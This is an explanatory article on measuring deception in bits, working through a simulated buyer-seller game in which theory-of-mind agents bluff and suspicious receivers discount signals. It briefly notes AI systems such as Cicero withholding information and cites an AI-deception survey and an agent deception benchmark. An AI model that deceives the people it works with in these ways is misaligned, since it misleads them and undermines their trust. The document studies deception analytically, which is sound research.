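# Mutual information between preferences and actions as a measure of deception

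## What does it mean to measure deception in bits?

In information theory, mutual information is the amount, usually measured in bits, that an observer can expect to learn about one thing by seeing another. Researchers who study deception apply it to what an agent wants and what the agent does. Suppose a woman has found the house she wants to buy. The owner would hold out for more money if they knew, so she keeps a blank face and asks about another house down the road. If buyers behave this way whether or not they like a house, the owner can learn very little from their behaviour about what they would pay, so the mutual information between the buyers' preferences and their behaviour is low.

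Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, start from the same feigned disinterest and study it in a simulated shop, where a buyer picks a fruit while a seller watches and then sets prices. The buyer is the sender, the agent whose actions carry information. The seller is the receiver, who sees the actions and responds to them. What the buyer likes is the hidden preference, r. The seller cannot see r but knows which values it could take, and begins with a prior p(r), a probability for each of those values. The buyer's policy, p(a|r), gives the probability of each action a for each preference she might have. A seller who knows the policy and sees an action can update by Bayes' rule:

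$$p(r|a) = \frac{p(a|r)\,p(r)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_r p(a|r)\,p(r)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the seller's belief after seeing the action. An action is evidence for a preference to the extent that buyers with that preference take it more often than buyers in general do. If buyers take it equally often whatever their preference, p(a|r) equals p(a), the two cancel, and the posterior equals the prior.

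### Entropy and mutual information

The arithmetic comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured information by a logarithm. Adding one relay to a device doubles the number of states it can hold, and it seemed natural to count that as one more unit of storage. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey.

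Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable. For the hidden preference it is

$$H(r) = -\sum_r p(r)\,\log_2 p(r)$$

The entropy H is zero when one value is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when k values are equally likely. Two equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) justifies the entropy formula by counting messages. A long message of N letters is one of roughly 2^(NH) that could plausibly have occurred, so whoever reads it gains about NH bits.

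Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen the action:

$$H(r|a) = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_r p(r|a)\,\log_2 p(r|a)$$

The weights p(a) matter here, because a very revealing action that the sender almost never takes should count for little. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(r;a) = H(r) - H(r|a)$$

Witten illustrates mutual information with a bad telephone line. Alice speaks, Bob mishears some of the letters, and the mutual information is the total information in what Alice sent minus the part Bob still lacks. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) uses playing cards. The suit of a random card carries 2 bits of uncertainty, and learning that the card is red leaves 1 bit, so colour and suit share 1 bit.

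Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing the action gives as much information about the preference as knowing the preference gives about the action. Chodrow adds that mutual information detects every kind of dependence, a property that matters a good deal for deception. A correlation coefficient, by contrast, can be zero when two variables depend on each other nonlinearly.

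### How far a belief moves

A second quantity compares two probability distributions over the same values. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In Chodrow's example, a player believes the four suits are equally common in a very large deck, but someone has secretly removed every black card. The KL divergence of the true deck from the believed one is 1 bit per card. Under the player's belief, the chance of drawing only red cards 100 times in a row is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. KL divergence thus measures how fast evidence accumulates against a wrong belief. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

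The divergence is also asymmetric. If the decks are swapped, so that the player expects only red cards but the deck is complete, the divergence is infinite, because the first black card conclusively proves him wrong. Careful users therefore state which distribution comes first. In the card example, as in Witten's account, the true distribution comes first.

For a receiver, the natural pair is posterior and prior. D(p(r|a)‖p(r)) measures how far one particular action moved the receiver's belief about the preference. Its average over actions turns out to be the mutual information, and the proof takes four lines:

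$$
\begin{aligned}
I(r;a) &= H(r) - H(r|a) \\
&= -\sum_{a,r} p(a,r)\log_2 p(r) + \sum_{a,r} p(a,r)\log_2 p(r|a) \\
&= \sum_a p(a) \sum_r p(r|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r|a)}{p(r)} \\
&= \sum_a p(a)\; D\big(p(r|a)\,\|\,p(r)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line writes p(r) as a sum over actions of the joint probability p(a,r). The third line combines the logarithms and splits p(a,r) into p(a) times p(r|a). So the amount the action reveals equals how far it shifts the receiver's beliefs, on average.

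They have the same answer only if the receiver knows the policy that the sender really follows, because the derivation uses the correct posterior, which the receiver can't compute otherwise. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), a study of artificial players who conceal which side they are on, explicitly assumes that the honest players update by Bayes' rule and that everyone knows the policy attached to each role. A real house owner has only an assumed policy, his own idea of how buyers behave, and where it is wrong, his belief will move by a different amount from the mutual information.

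### A buyer with two possible tastes

Let a buyer prefer either apples or oranges, with equal probability, and let her take one fruit while the seller looks on. The entropy of her preference is 1 bit. Suppose that she takes the fruit she prefers 90% of the time. After seeing her take an apple, the seller puts the probability that she prefers apples at 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

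By symmetry, an orange also leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The divergence of the posterior (0.9, 0.1) from the prior (0.5, 0.5) is also 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits.

If the buyer instead takes the apple every time, regardless of her preference, her action carries 0 bits about that preference because the posterior equals the prior. Economists call this pooling. A buyer who chose by tossing a coin would also reveal nothing about her preference, though her choices would look much less consistent. The table adds two intermediate policies.

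| Buyer's policy | Takes apple if she prefers apples | Takes apple if she prefers oranges | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits |
| Careless | 70% | 30% | 0.119 bits |
| Half-pooling | 100% | 50% | 0.311 bits |
| Pooling | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

When the buyer follows her taste 70% of the time instead of 90%, the information falls by more than three quarters, so the measure is far from proportional to how often she follows it. The measure is also an average, which can hide large differences between actions. The half-pooling buyer's actions give the seller 0.311 bits on average. When she takes an orange, he gains a full bit because he knows her preference for certain. When she takes an apple, as she does three times in four, he gains only 0.08 bits.

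The prior also affects how many bits an action transmits. Suppose that nine buyers in ten prefer apples and the mostly honest policy stays the same. The seller then starts with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the action transmits 0.211 bits instead of 0.531, although no buyer has changed her behaviour. If a buyer chooses an orange, the seller's confidence that she prefers apples falls from 90% to 50%. He is now more uncertain than before, even though his belief has moved by 0.74 bits of KL divergence. A single action can therefore raise the seller's uncertainty, but the average over all actions cannot.

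The mostly honest buyer is mathematically the same as a faulty disk drive. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* describes a drive that flips one stored bit in ten, an example of a binary symmetric channel. The book's simplest remedy is to store every bit three times and take a majority vote, which cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%. A seller can do the same by watching one buyer make three independent choices. This doesn't help against pooling, because the buyer's choices then carry no information about her preferences, however many the seller sees. The buyer's noise can also be deliberate, and she profits from it, whereas the drive's errors are accidents that both sender and receiver want to remove.

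For a seller, the mutual information is an upper limit on the information the observed action can provide about the preference. The data processing inequality, which Chodrow proves, implies that no processing of the action can extract more than it already carries. The seller can still make more observations, and Witten shows that a second one never lowers the total information about the preference.

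Real preferences seldom take only two values. In the simulated shop of Alon and colleagues, the buyer's liking for apples can lie anywhere from 0 to 10. For continuous quantities like this, entropy can be negative, and as Chodrow points out, it changes with the coordinates used to describe the distribution. KL divergence has neither problem. Mutual information also avoids both, because the identity above still holds with an integral in place of the sum over preferences.

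### Where the receiver's model comes from

To use Bayes' rule, a seller needs p(a|r), a model of how preferences lead to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning supplies one. It infers rewards from observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that earn given rewards. It usually assumes that agents weigh reward against effort, with some noise, so they choose better options more often. Alon and colleagues give the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. The long walk is evidence of a preference for the café, and an onlooker could infer much less if the café were next to the desk. Psychologists have used such models, which they call the "naïve utility calculus", to describe how people infer one another's preferences, and Alon and colleagues cite evidence that five-year-olds already make intricate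 inferences of this kind. The method is "naïve" because it assumes that the people being observed are not choosing their actions to influence what the observer infers.

Theory of mind, the ability to consider the beliefs, intentions and desires of others, lets a buyer exploit that weakness. Alon and colleagues number its levels from −1. A ToM(−1) buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth the walk. A ToM(0) seller applies inverse reinforcement learning to such a buyer. A ToM(1) buyer predicts what the ToM(0) seller will conclude from each choice and takes that into account when choosing. A ToM(2) seller expects this and interprets the choice accordingly, and a ToM(3) buyer plans around the ToM(2) seller. Each agent assumes the other is exactly one level below itself, so its model is wrong whenever the other is at a different level. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that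 people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, so the highest levels are better read as a theoretical exercise than as a description of real shoppers.

### Hiding, misleading and lying

People use "deception" for several kinds of conduct that the arithmetic treats differently. A buyer who keeps the same blank face in every house hides her preference, so the owner learns nothing about it but need not come to believe anything false. A buyer misleads if she lingers admiringly in a house she does not want so that the owner of the one she does want will drop the price. A lie requires an assertion, such as "we have already made an offer elsewhere" when no offer exists, and it misleads nobody if the owner sees through it. A silent buyer in a fruit shop cannot lie, but she can mislead. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a later paper on the same task, describes the more sophisticated buyers as faking interest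 in an item they do not want.

Scholars define deception differently. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes some definitions that require a false statement and others that require an intention to cause a false belief. It prefers to define deception by its effects, as causing false beliefs that change what the receiver does in ways that benefit the signaller. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the withheld fact, the fact was material, and its absence would leave the user with a false understanding in that context. By that standard, much of what lowers mutual information, such as a buyer's shyness, is not deception.

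By design, the number of bits a message carries does not depend on whether it is true. Shannon's opening paragraphs call the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, introducing Shannon's theory, warned in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same information. In the fruit shop, a buyer who took the fruit she liked *less* nine times in ten would transmit the same 0.531 bits to a seller who knew her habit.

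### Three questions about one exchange

One number cannot measure all of this, so Alon and colleagues use three, each for a different aspect of the exchange between buyer and seller.

The mutual information I(r;a) measures how much the sender's action a reveals about its preferences r, so a lower value means the sender is hiding more. It is computed from the sender's real policy and the prior, and the receiver's opinions don't affect it.

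The divergence D(p(r|a)‖p(r)) measures how far the receiver's belief moves, where p(r|a) is the receiver's own posterior, whether or not it is correct. Alon and colleagues interpret a small value as skepticism, in which the receiver gives the signal little weight because the sender may have chosen it to influence that belief.

The divergence D(p_actual(a|r)‖p_assumed(a|r)) measures how wrong the receiver's model of the sender is. It compares the sender's actual policy with the one the receiver assumes, and has one value for each preference r. Alon and colleagues use it to measure how well a ruse works, which they distinguish from merely hiding information.

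The three quantities can differ in the two-taste shop. If the buyer always takes an apple, whatever she prefers, but the seller believes she is mostly honest, her action carries 0 bits of information about her preference, yet his belief moves by 0.531 bits. His model of her is off by 0.15 bits if she prefers apples and by 3.32 bits if she prefers oranges, because he expected a buyer who prefers oranges to take an apple only one time in ten, and she does it every time.

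## How does a buyer hide its preference from a seller who is watching?

A buyer who always picks the apple, whatever she prefers, reveals nothing about her preference, but if she prefers oranges, she ends up with the fruit she likes less. In the simulated shop of Alon and colleagues, she may accept this to save money, because the seller sets his prices after watching what she picks, and an honest pick can cost her more than a misleading one.

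### One visit to the shop

The buyer enters a corridor shaped like a T, with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. She walks to one of them and eats it. Her utility from fruit i at this stage is its reward to her minus the distance she walked:

$$U_1(i) = r(i) - d(i)$$

The seller watches. He knows both distances but neither reward, and he now sets a price m for each fruit. Finally, the buyer has to buy one fruit, j, at his price, and she eats that too:

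$$U_3(j) = r(j) - m(j)$$

The buyer's total is the sum of the two utilities, with no discount for the delay. The seller's total is m(j), the price of the fruit she buys. He earns nothing from the fruit she eats at the start, so her walk matters to him only as evidence of her preferences.

Alon and colleagues make the two rewards sum to 10, and do the same with the distances and the prices. If the apple is 3 steps away, for example, the orange is 7 steps away. The apple's reward, distance and price are written r, d and m, so the orange's are 10 − r, 10 − d and 10 − m. Raising one price lowers the other by the same amount, so the seller only has to decide which fruit to make expensive, and for that he needs to know which one the buyer wants. His prior for r is uniform between 0 and 10.

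The buyer and seller meet only once, so neither can learn from earlier visits. The buyer has no reputation to protect, and the seller observes her only once.

### A buyer who ignores the seller

The ToM(−1) buyer treats the walk and the purchase as two unrelated decisions. On the walk, the apple's advantage over the orange is

$$(r - d) - \big[(10 - r) - (10 - d)\big] = 2(r - d)$$

A softmax policy turns this advantage into a probability. With two options, it applies the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the advantage multiplied by β, the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the buyer tosses a coin, and as β grows she takes the better option ever more reliably. With β = 0.5, the factor of 2 disappears:

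$$P(\text{apple}\,|\,r,d) = \sigma\big(2\beta(r-d)\big) = \sigma(r-d)$$

She is indifferent when the apple is worth exactly the walk. She takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the walk, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. The same formula describes what she buys at the end, with the price m in place of the distance d.

How much does such a choice reveal? Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be calculated from the side of the action, as the entropy of her choice minus the part that is only noise:

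$$I(r;a) = h(\bar P) - \frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10} h\big(\sigma(r-d)\big)\,dr$$

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and P̄ is the chance that a buyer of unknown taste takes the apple. Alon and colleagues plot this quantity against distance but don't state values in their text, so the values below follow from the formula. With the apple at distance 5, P̄ is one half, so the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Of that, 0.46 bits are noise and 0.54 bits are information about her taste. With the apple at distance 1, P̄ is 0.87 and the entropy is 0.56 bits. Subtracting 0.33 bits of noise leaves 0.23 bits of information about her taste.

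The published curve has the same shape, with the choice most informative when the two fruits are about equally far away. When the apple is next to the door, most buyers take it because it is close, so the seller learns little from the choice. Even a buyer that isn't trying to hide its preference reveals less than half as much at distance 1 as at distance 5.

The value of β is uncertain. Alon and colleagues define it as an inverse temperature in their equations, but they describe 0.5 as a *temperature* in the caption to their plots. That would make the inverse temperature 2, and the buyer would choose the better option much more reliably. They also say that a seller expects a buyer with r = 6 and d = 5 to take the apple with a probability of almost 1. This fits the caption better, since an inverse temperature of 2 gives 0.98 and one of 0.5 gives 0.73. If the caption is right, the naive buyer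 reveals 0.88 bits at distance 5 and 0.36 bits at distance 1. The curve is higher but still peaks in the middle.

### What the seller charges

The ToM(0) seller runs this buyer's policy backwards. Because his prior is flat, his posterior after she takes the apple has the same shape as the policy itself:

$$p(r\,|\,\text{apple},d) = \frac{\sigma(r-d)}{\int_0^{10}\sigma(s-d)\,ds}$$

Values of r well below d become improbable, and values well above d remain about equally likely. He then looks for the apple price that brings in the most money, given that a buyer who turns down the apple must buy the orange:

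$$m^* = \arg\max_m \int_0^{10} \Big[m\,\sigma(r-m) + (10-m)\big(1-\sigma(r-m)\big)\Big]\,p(r\,|\,\text{apple},d)\,dr$$

Alon and colleagues print only the first term of the formula, the income from the fruit being priced. The second term follows from the rule that the buyer has to buy something.

The problem can be solved by hand if the noise is left out, a simplification that is not in the published paper but shows where the prices come from. A noiseless naive buyer takes the apple only if r is greater than d. Seeing her take it therefore tells the seller that r lies somewhere between d and 10, with every value in that range equally likely. She will later buy the apple only if r is greater than m. For any price of at least d, his expected takings are

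$$\frac{(10-m)(2m-d)}{10-d}$$

and they are highest at m = 5 + d/4. For an apple more than about 6.7 steps away, that peak falls below d. He then simply charges d, the most that every buyer who made the walk is willing to pay.

With no evidence, the seller would charge 5 for each fruit. After the buyer takes an apple, it will cost 5.25 if it was 1 step away, 6.25 if it was 5 steps away, and 8 if it was 8 steps away, though Alon and colleagues describe the last price as just short of 8. When a buyer walks a long way for a fruit she loves, the seller takes most of the benefit from her by raising the price.

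### Planning through the seller's prices

Before she walks anywhere, the ToM(1) buyer works out the prices that would follow each choice. The value she gives to taking fruit i is

$$Q(i) = U_1(i) + \mathbb{E}\big[U_3 \,\big|\, m^*(i)\big]$$

where m\*(i) stands for the prices he will set after seeing her take i. She passes these values through the same softmax. When she comes to buy, there are no further prices to influence, so she chooses exactly as a naive buyer would. Only the walk is strategic.

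One buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, but the orange is 9 steps away and the apple is only 1. At the noiseless seller's prices, her two options compare as follows.

| | She takes the orange | She takes the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus walk | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Later price of an orange | 9 | 4.75 |
| Gain from then buying an orange | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1.0 | 4.25 |

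Taking the apple leaves her 1 unit worse off at first, but the bluff lowers the later price of an orange by 4.25, so she gains overall. Alon and colleagues call this a gambit, after the chess opening in which a player gives up a piece for a better position.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) classifies the buyer's trick as *indirect* manipulation, since she changes what the seller perceives but not how he makes decisions. The paper describes her aim as giving him false beliefs about her preferences so that he will sell her the fruit she wants for less.

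False belief seems to account for little of the buyer's saving in this case. A seller who had seen nothing would charge 5 for an orange. The bluff lowers the price to 4.75 because it slightly raises his estimate of how much she likes apples. Of the 4.25 she saves, 4 comes from not walking nine steps towards an orange in plain view, and only 0.25 comes from misleading him. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2026 summary of his own research, Alon says that the buyer feigns interest in the fruit she likes less to make the seller disregard what he sees. That fits the arithmetic well, since the seller ends up charging nearly what he would have charged if he had seen nothing.

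*ℵ-IPOMDP*, a later paper by the same group, sets out four formal conditions for calling a policy deceptive. The policy must pay the deceiver at least as well as any alternative, it must lead the victim to think some false type at least as likely as the true one, the false belief must change the victim's actions to the deceiver's benefit, and the deceiver must reason more deeply than the victim. The orange lover's bluff meets all four. The noiseless seller has ruled out her real taste altogether, since he believes nobody walks 1 step for an apple worth 0.5. The paper measures the harm to the victim against what he would have done had he seen through the bluff. Here, he would have ignored her choice and charged 5, so he loses only 0.25.

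### Three ways to bend a policy

With the apple at distance 1, the noiseless calculation predicts that every buyer takes it, whatever its taste. Orange lovers take it as a bluff, and everyone else takes it because it is close. This holds for any apple nearer than about 1.8 steps. In the simulation by Alon and colleagues, the ToM(1) buyer pools in this way when the apple is between 0 and 2 steps away. With noise restored, the orange lover in the example would bluff about 99% of the time if 0.5 is a temperature, but only about 70% if it is an inverse temperature, which is another reason to trust the caption.

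When the apple is far away, at distance 7, a naive buyer is indifferent if it is worth exactly 7, but the simulated ToM(1) buyer does not favour it until it is worth about 7.5. Suppose it is worth 7.25 to her. If she takes it, she gains 0.25 on the walk. The noiseless seller then charges her 7 for the next one, so she gains another 0.25. If she instead takes the orange, which is 3 steps away and worth 2.75 to her, she loses 0.25. But the seller now thinks she likes oranges and prices the apple at 4.25. She buys it and gains 2.75 in total, compared with 0.5 for the honest choice.

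In this region the buyer's actions still reveal quite a lot about her preference. Buyers who like apples very much still walk to them, and only those with a moderate preference hold back. The calculation without noise puts the point of indifference at about 8.4, considerably further out than in the simulation, so it explains the direction of the shift but not its size.

Alon and colleagues report that a ToM(0) seller expects a buyer with r = 6, who mildly prefers apples, to take the apple almost every time, but the ToM(1) buyer does so only about half the time. If she takes the apple, she gains 1 on the walk. The seller then charges 6.25 for apples and 3.75 for oranges, so she buys an orange worth 4 to her and gains another 0.25. If she takes the orange, she loses 1 on the walk, but apples then cost 3.75 and she gains 2.25 by buying one. Both choices gain her 1.25 in total, so a softmax buyer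 picks between them at random. The same is true for every r between 3.75 and 6.25, because the better price makes up for whatever the buyer gives up on the walk.

### How much less the action reveals

These policy changes affect the mutual information. Alon and colleagues find that the ToM(1) buyer's choice is significantly less informative about her preference than the naive buyer's, particularly when one of the fruits is close. The ToM(1) buyer's curve also rises between distances 3 and 3.5 and falls between 4 and 5, so it dips towards the middle, where the naive buyer's curve peaks.

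The table's values are calculated from the equations. The first column of bits uses the softmax policy with β = 0.5 as an inverse temperature, and the other two omit the noise to compare the naive and planning buyers directly. Values for distances above 5 mirror those for distances below 5.

| Distance to apple | Naive buyer, β = 0.5 | Naive buyer, no noise | ToM(1) buyer, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
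| 1 | 0.23 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.35 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 3 | 0.45 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 4 | 0.52 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 5 | 0.54 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.75 bits |

Even this crude version reproduces the main features of the published curve. At distance 1 the mutual information is zero. At distance 4 the buyer hides very little. At distance 5 the information dips because a quarter of possible tastes fall in the band where she chooses at random.

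Very few buyers have to change their behaviour to bring the mutual information at distance 1 down to zero. Without noise, nine in ten naive buyers already take the near apple, and only the keenest orange lovers walk past it. Once they take the apple too, the seller can't learn anything about a buyer's preference from her choice. Apple lovers become harder to read without changing their behaviour, because the orange lovers now imitate them.

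The number of bits a buyer hides is also a poor guide to how much money she makes. At distance 1, the loss is 0.47 bits, and the orange lover in the example makes a net profit of 3.25. At distance 5, the ToM(1) buyer's choice carries a quarter of a bit less information about her preference than the naive buyer's because she is indifferent, but without noise she earns no more than if she had taken the fruit she preferred.

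### Where the hiding comes from

The buyer's utility has no term for the seller's beliefs, and neither agent is rewarded or penalised for the number of bits transmitted. Alon and colleagues compute the mutual information only afterwards, as a measurement. They contrast this with earlier work in which designers explicitly rewarded agents for hiding. They place their own work in the "reward is enough" tradition, which holds that complex social behaviour does not need such hand-crafted rewards. An account of the 2022 workshop version by Alon and colleagues attributes the deception solely to theory of mind and a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict.

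The equation for Q shows that both ingredients are necessary. If the seller had to post his prices before the buyer came in, her expected gain from the purchase would be the same whichever fruit she walked to, so it would cancel when she compared the two. The apple's advantage would again be 2(r − d), and a buyer who understood the seller perfectly would behave exactly like one who ignored him. A buyer who cannot foresee his prices also has no reason to bluff, however much they hurt her.

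*ℵ-IPOMDP* generalises the point by splitting an action's effect on an agent's total reward into an immediate part and a later part. The later part arises because the action changes the other agent's belief, which changes that agent's policy, which changes the first agent's future reward. If any of these links is missing, only the immediate part remains. The chain doesn't always favour secrecy. In a cooperative game the agents share a goal, so an agent who can shape the other's beliefs has a reason to reveal what she knows. Alon and colleagues therefore attribute deception to theory of mind combined with misaligned utilities, not to theory of mind alone.

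*ℵ-IPOMDP* finds a similar effect in a simulated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender is either self-interested, in which case it should refuse until the offers improve, or making offers at random, in which case refusing is pointless. A ToM(1) sender opens with a generous offer that a self-interested sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts them sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. On average, the sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects. As in the fruit example, the sender maximises only its own payoff and makes an early sacrifice for a later gain.

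Deception "emerges" in these simulations only in a narrow sense. The designers didn't tell the buyer to bluff, but they gave her an exact copy of the seller's reasoning, including his prior and the noise he expects in her choices. They also made the seller unable to suspect her. Under these conditions, a buyer who plans by searching every branch will find a bluff whenever one would benefit her. The simulations don't show how an agent might acquire such a model of the seller.

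Other artificial agents behave similarly without any such model. Alon and colleagues mention the ruses of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, and the way Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, withholds information. They call this deception model-free because it comes from trial and error rather than an explicit calculation of what the opponent will infer, and they note that such systems are sometimes easy to trick themselves. The buyer does make that calculation, but its accuracy depends on how well she understands the seller. If he is less trusting than she supposes, she may get little or no discount for walking to an apple she did not want.

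## How is a receiver's skepticism measured, and how much information survives it?

The ToM(2) seller knows that buyers bluff. He expects a ToM(1) buyer, one who plans around a trusting seller's prices, and he updates his belief with her policy instead of the naive buyer's:

$$p_2(r\,|\,a,d) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ToM}(1)}(a\,|\,r,d)\;p(r)$$

Alon and colleagues measure the receiver's skepticism by how far the sender's choice moves the receiver's belief, using the divergence D(p(r|a)‖p(r)). A lower value means more skepticism.

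### Near apples and far apples

When the apple is 1 step away, the ToM(1) buyer takes it whichever fruit she prefers. The seller knows this, so his posterior equals his prior and the divergence is zero. In the simulation, he ignores the choice and prices the two fruits alike. As the apple moves further away, bluffing takes the buyer more effort and fewer orange lovers try it. The seller starts to raise the price of apples, though more slowly than the distance grows.

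Once the apple is further away than the orange, buyers bluff by taking the orange. A buyer who walks past the orange to the apple must like apples very much, so the ToM(2) seller treats her choice as strong evidence of her preference.

We can work out the size of the effect by leaving out the noise, as in the calculation of the trusting seller's prices. When the buyer takes the apple, the seller then learns only that r is above some cutoff c, and the divergence is log₂(10/(10 − c)). The trusting ToM(0) seller sets c to the distance walked, while the ToM(2) seller sets it to the value of r at which a ToM(1) buyer would switch from the orange to the apple.

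| Distance to apple | ToM(2) seller's cutoff | Belief change, ToM(0) | Belief change, ToM(2) | Apple price, ToM(0) | Apple price, ToM(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 bits | 0 bits | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.32 bits | 0.04 bits | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.51 bits | 0.26 bits | 5.75 | 5.41 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.74 bits | 0.46 bits | 6.00 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 7.25 | 1.32 bits | 1.86 bits | 6.50 | 7.25 |
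| 7 | 8.38 | 1.74 bits | 2.62 bits | 7.00 | 8.38 |
| 8 | 9.75 | 2.32 bits | 5.32 bits | 8.00 | 9.75 |

The suspicious seller updates his belief less than the trusting seller does when a near apple is chosen, but more when a far apple is chosen. At distance 8, his belief shifts more than twice as much as the trusting seller's. He discounts choices that a bluffer would make and gives extra weight to choices that a bluffer would avoid, so his suspicion doesn't make him generally reluctant to update.

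Alon and colleagues describe the disregard for near apples as rational "deliberate ignorance", the practice of purposely discarding signals. The seller loses no information here by ignoring a choice that every buyer makes, but he also gains very little. Against ToM(1) buyers with the apple at distance 1, the noiseless seller who ignores the choice earns 5.00 per customer, and the one who trusts it earns 4.99. At distance 7, the suspicious seller earns 5.58 and the trusting one 5.33. About nine-tenths of that difference comes from believing the few buyers who walked to the far apple and charging them more.

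### What a small belief change can mean

A trusting seller can also have a small divergence, simply because he expected the action. Take the ToM(0) seller with the noisy naive policy σ(r − d) and the apple 1 step away. If the buyer takes the apple, his belief moves by 0.05 bits. If she takes the orange, it moves by 1.44 bits. He trusts her equally in both cases, but he expected 87% of buyers to take the apple. Weighting the two values by how often each choice occurs gives 0.23 bits, the mutual information for the naive buyer at that distance. (If the published setting of 0.5 is a temperature and not an inverse temperature, the two values are 0.09 and 2.73 bits.)

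The divergence also changes with the layout of the shop, even when the seller's attitude to buyers stays the same. With the apple at distance 5, the same seller's beliefs shift by 0.54 bits whichever fruit the buyer takes, more than ten times as much as when he sees a buyer take the apple at distance 1.

Alon and colleagues plot the divergence only for the closer fruit, which the buyer is more likely to take. Their curve for the ToM(2) seller therefore lies below the one for the ToM(0) seller and reaches zero where the buyer pools. They discuss the far apples, where the suspicious seller updates more strongly, in the text but don't plot them.

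According to a footnote in the paper, the divergence distinguishes skepticism from agreement with a prior belief. If the buyer's action agrees with what the seller already believes about her taste, the mean of his belief stays the same, which could look like skepticism. But his belief becomes more certain, so its variance falls and the divergence is above zero. If he knows that the action is uninformative, both the mean and the variance stay the same and the divergence is exactly zero.

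That reply is correct, but the divergence can be small. If a seller's belief follows a bell curve and an action halves its variance without moving its mean, the divergence is only 0.14 bits. The footnote shows how to distinguish a seller who learned something from one who learned nothing, but not how to tell whether a divergence of 0.05 bits indicates a suspicious seller or an unsurprising action.

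A fairer test would compare the receiver with one who has the same prior and takes the same action at face value. On this test, the ToM(2) seller loses only 0.05 bits by ignoring the near apple, because even a trusting seller would have learned almost nothing from it. With the far apple, the ToM(2) seller learns more than a trusting seller would, a result that doesn't fit naturally on a single scale from trust to skepticism.

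### A buyer who expects suspicion

The ToM(3) buyer takes the ToM(2) seller's prices into account when she plans, but Alon and colleagues find that she has almost no opportunity to deceive him. She behaves much like the ToM(1) buyer and adds only small ruses, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away.

An example without noise shows why the buyer keeps bluffing. The apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and she values them at 0.1 and 9.9. With a trusting seller, her best choice is to walk to the orange, gaining 1.9, and then buy another for 8, gaining 1.9 more. Her total is 3.8, compared with 3.5 if she bluffs by taking the apple. A suspicious seller, however, knows that only buyers who value oranges very highly walk that far, so he would charge her 9.75, and honesty would bring her total to just 2.05. She instead takes the apple, loses 1.9, and buys an orange for 4.94, for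 a total of 3.06. Bluffing is now her better choice, even though it lowers the price by only 0.06 from the 5 that a seller who had seen nothing would charge.

So the buyers who like oranges most now act as the bluffers do, and at distance 2 the mutual information falls from 0.17 bits for the ToM(1) buyer to zero. The same calculation gives a fall from 0.64 to 0.50 bits at distance 3, a fall from 0.85 to 0.82 at distance 4, and no change from 0.75 at distance 5. The suspicious seller's harsh reading of an orange also costs him money in this case, because the trusting seller would have sold this buyer an orange for 8.

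In the published simulation, the two buyers' mutual information moves in opposite directions in parts of the range between distances 3 and 7. From 3 to 3.5 it rises for the ToM(1) buyer and falls for the ToM(3) buyer, and from 4 to 5 the reverse happens. Alon and colleagues attribute this to the ToM(2) seller, who pays more attention to choices when the ToM(1) buyer's choices reveal more, so the ToM(3) buyer must reveal less. They suggest that the pattern may be stronger in a less constrained setting.

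The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from short stretches of two curves. Without noise, both curves rise between 3 and 3.5 and are lower at 5 than at 4, so their movement in opposite directions seems to depend on the randomness in the buyers' choices.

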